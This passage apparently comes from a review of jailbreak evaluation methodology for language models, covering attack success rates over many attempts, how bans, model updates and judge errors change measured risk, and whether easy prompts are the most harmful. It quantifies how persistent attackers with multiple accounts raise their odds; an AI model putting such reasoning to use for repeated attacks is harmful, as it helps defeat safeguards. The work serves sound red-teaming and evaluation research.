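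| Nothing | over 99.9% | 63% |
| The attacker doubles *p* after every 250 attempts | over 99.9% | 98% |
| Each failure carries a 1% risk of a permanent ban | 92% | 9% |
| The developer fixes the weakness after 500 attempts | over 99.9% | 39% |

These changes between attempts strongly affect the hard prompt's risk because it needs many tries, whereas the easy prompt usually succeeds before they matter.

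If an attacker learns from earlier attempts, the true risk is higher than the forecast. Biroli excludes such attacks from his model, which assumes that the attacker draws every variation independently and in the same way. But if the attacker learns nothing useful and each revision closely resembles the last failure, the attempts tend to fail together, and the risk is lower than a forecast based on independent attempts with the same average *p*.

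Bans lower the risk, but much less if new accounts are easy to get. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and each failure brings a ban with probability *c*. An attacker who keeps trying until they succeed or are banned then has a *p*/(*p* + *c*(1 − *p*)) chance of success. For *p* = 0.001 and *c* = 0.01, this is 9% with one account and about 61% with ten.

Schwinn and colleagues left commercial models out of their study because harmful queries often led to account suspensions and because providers change models without notice. A suspension can end an evaluation before it reaches the hardest prompts. If the model changes partway through, the recorded success rate is an average over two versions.

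Model updates can raise or lower the risk. Fixing a known jailbreak lowers it. An update that changes which prompts work, without making the model safer on average, raises the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds with a given prompt. Under the Beta distribution above, about 14% of prompts are still unbroken after 500 attempts. If the developer then replaced the model with one whose *p* for each prompt was unrelated to the old value, about 2% of prompts would remain unbroken after another 500 attempts, compared with 10.6% if the model had stayed the same.

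Most updates probably change much less than this. But Chang and colleagues found that even identically trained models break on different jailbreaks, so retraining a model with the same method could change which prompts work.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, and argue that a comparison is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying quantities must be worth comparing. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Even perfect data wouldn't show which treatment was better. Comparing success after 392 attempts with success after one attempt is the same kind of mistake.

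The second condition, measurement validity, requires each success rate to be a good estimate of the quantity it stands for. The requests must represent the attacker's goals, and the judge must apply the intended definition of success. Using the same requests and judge on both systems isn't enough, because the judge's errors may differ between them.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge gives the correct verdict on 80% of responses from each. The judge nevertheless records success rates of 60% for the first system and 46% for the second. It catches 90% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, but for the second system it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful response,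 but rarely made this mistake with other models. The researchers recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack.

These conditions also apply to a fitted tail. Biroli kept the model, requests and judge constant and changed only how strongly he perturbed each request. The median *p* rose from about 0.1% at the lowest strength to 4% at the highest. On a set of HarmBench requests, the typical *p* ranged from about 2% to 7% across categories when Granite was the judge. With stricter labels, these differences were no longer statistically significant. A tail exponent therefore describes a particular combination of model, attack, judge and requests.

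A few hard requests can determine the exponent at large *k*, as in Kazdan and colleagues' example of a small power law that eventually outlasts a larger one. An evaluator who left such requests out would see similar results after a few attempts, but would predict a much faster fall in the share of unbroken requests.

### Repeating an attack

A jailbreak that worked once may not work again. If *p* follows the Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4 across queries, a query that succeeded on its first attempt has a 26% chance of succeeding on the next. Reporting only the first result would make these queries look as if they always succeed.

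Monteuuis and colleagues propose counting a jailbreak as successful only if all *k* attempts succeed. The expected rate is then the average of p^k, which falls as *k* grows, whereas ASR@k rises. In the Beta example, 41% of queries succeed at least once in ten attempts, but only 0.02% succeed all ten times. The second figure depends on the tail of easy prompts and would be more useful to someone worried about an attack that many people copy.

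However, their experiments mostly measure the judge's consistency. At a judge temperature of 0, requiring more verdicts of "harmful" made no difference. They attribute the whole decline at higher temperatures to the judge. Repeating the test with new responses from the model would show more directly how reliable a jailbreak is.

They also ran each attack with five random seeds. The success rate usually varied by up to 20 percentage points between runs, and by 50 points in the most extreme case. The evaluation set had only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moved the rate by ten points. If each prompt had an independent 50% chance of success in every run, the gap between the best and worst of five runs would average about 37 points. Most of the variation could therefore be chance, which is a reason to use more prompts. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same across seeds.

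Changing the number of attempts can change which attack ranks higher. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request with one that places it in a fictional scenario. Against Vicuna, an older open model, the rewriting attack succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses per request, and the fictional one succeeded on 32% with a single response. When both had up to five responses, the rewriting attack succeeded on 16% and the fictional one on 66%. The rewriting attack also had fewer starting points in the second test, so the reversal isn't due only to the number of responses.

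### Are the easiest prompts the most harmful?

A success rate gives every violation the same weight. Suppose request A has p = 0.5 and a success causes one unit of harm, while request B has p = 0.001 and a success causes 10,000 units. If an attacker tries each request once, A accounts for nearly all the expected violations, but the expected harm is 0.5 units from A and 10 from B. In that case, the hard-prompt tail matters more than the average success rate suggests.

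None of these studies rated how harmful each request was and compared the ratings with *p*. Results by category are the closest available evidence. These are Zhang's average harmful-response rates across the six models and 12 sets of judge instructions:

| Category | Requests | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% |
| Cybercrime | 65–70 | 15.0% |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% |
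| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.4% |
| Other harmful requests | 22 | 0.8% |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% |

Rates don't rise or fall consistently with severity. Copyright violations were more common than help with chemical or biological weapons, which is usually more dangerous. But harassment was the rarest, and cybercrime, which can do serious damage, was among the most common. Each model gave only one response per request, so these averages don't show how *p* varies within a category.

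Some prompts succeed often because they aren't very harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts from an earlier study that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. In some categories, 80% to 94% of the prompts succeeded without a jailbreak. One of the prompts about adult content asked for tips on using dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of ten prompts about political activities, answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline and answering two would clearly be allowed.

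This suggests that the easy-prompt tail of some benchmarks contains many mild requests, but not that severe requests are always hard. The judge's definition of harm also matters. Schwinn and colleagues labelled a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a harassing message can do harm as soon as the model writes it, while instructions for a harmful activity may need to be correct to be useful. Counting every attempt to comply as harmful can therefore overstate the danger from instructions while accurately describing the danger from harassment.

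Evaluators could report a separate ASR@k curve for each severity level, but the most severe categories often have few requests. If an evaluator tested all 56 of HarmBench's chemical and biological requests and none succeeded within *k* attempts, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar requests that would succeed would still be about 5%.
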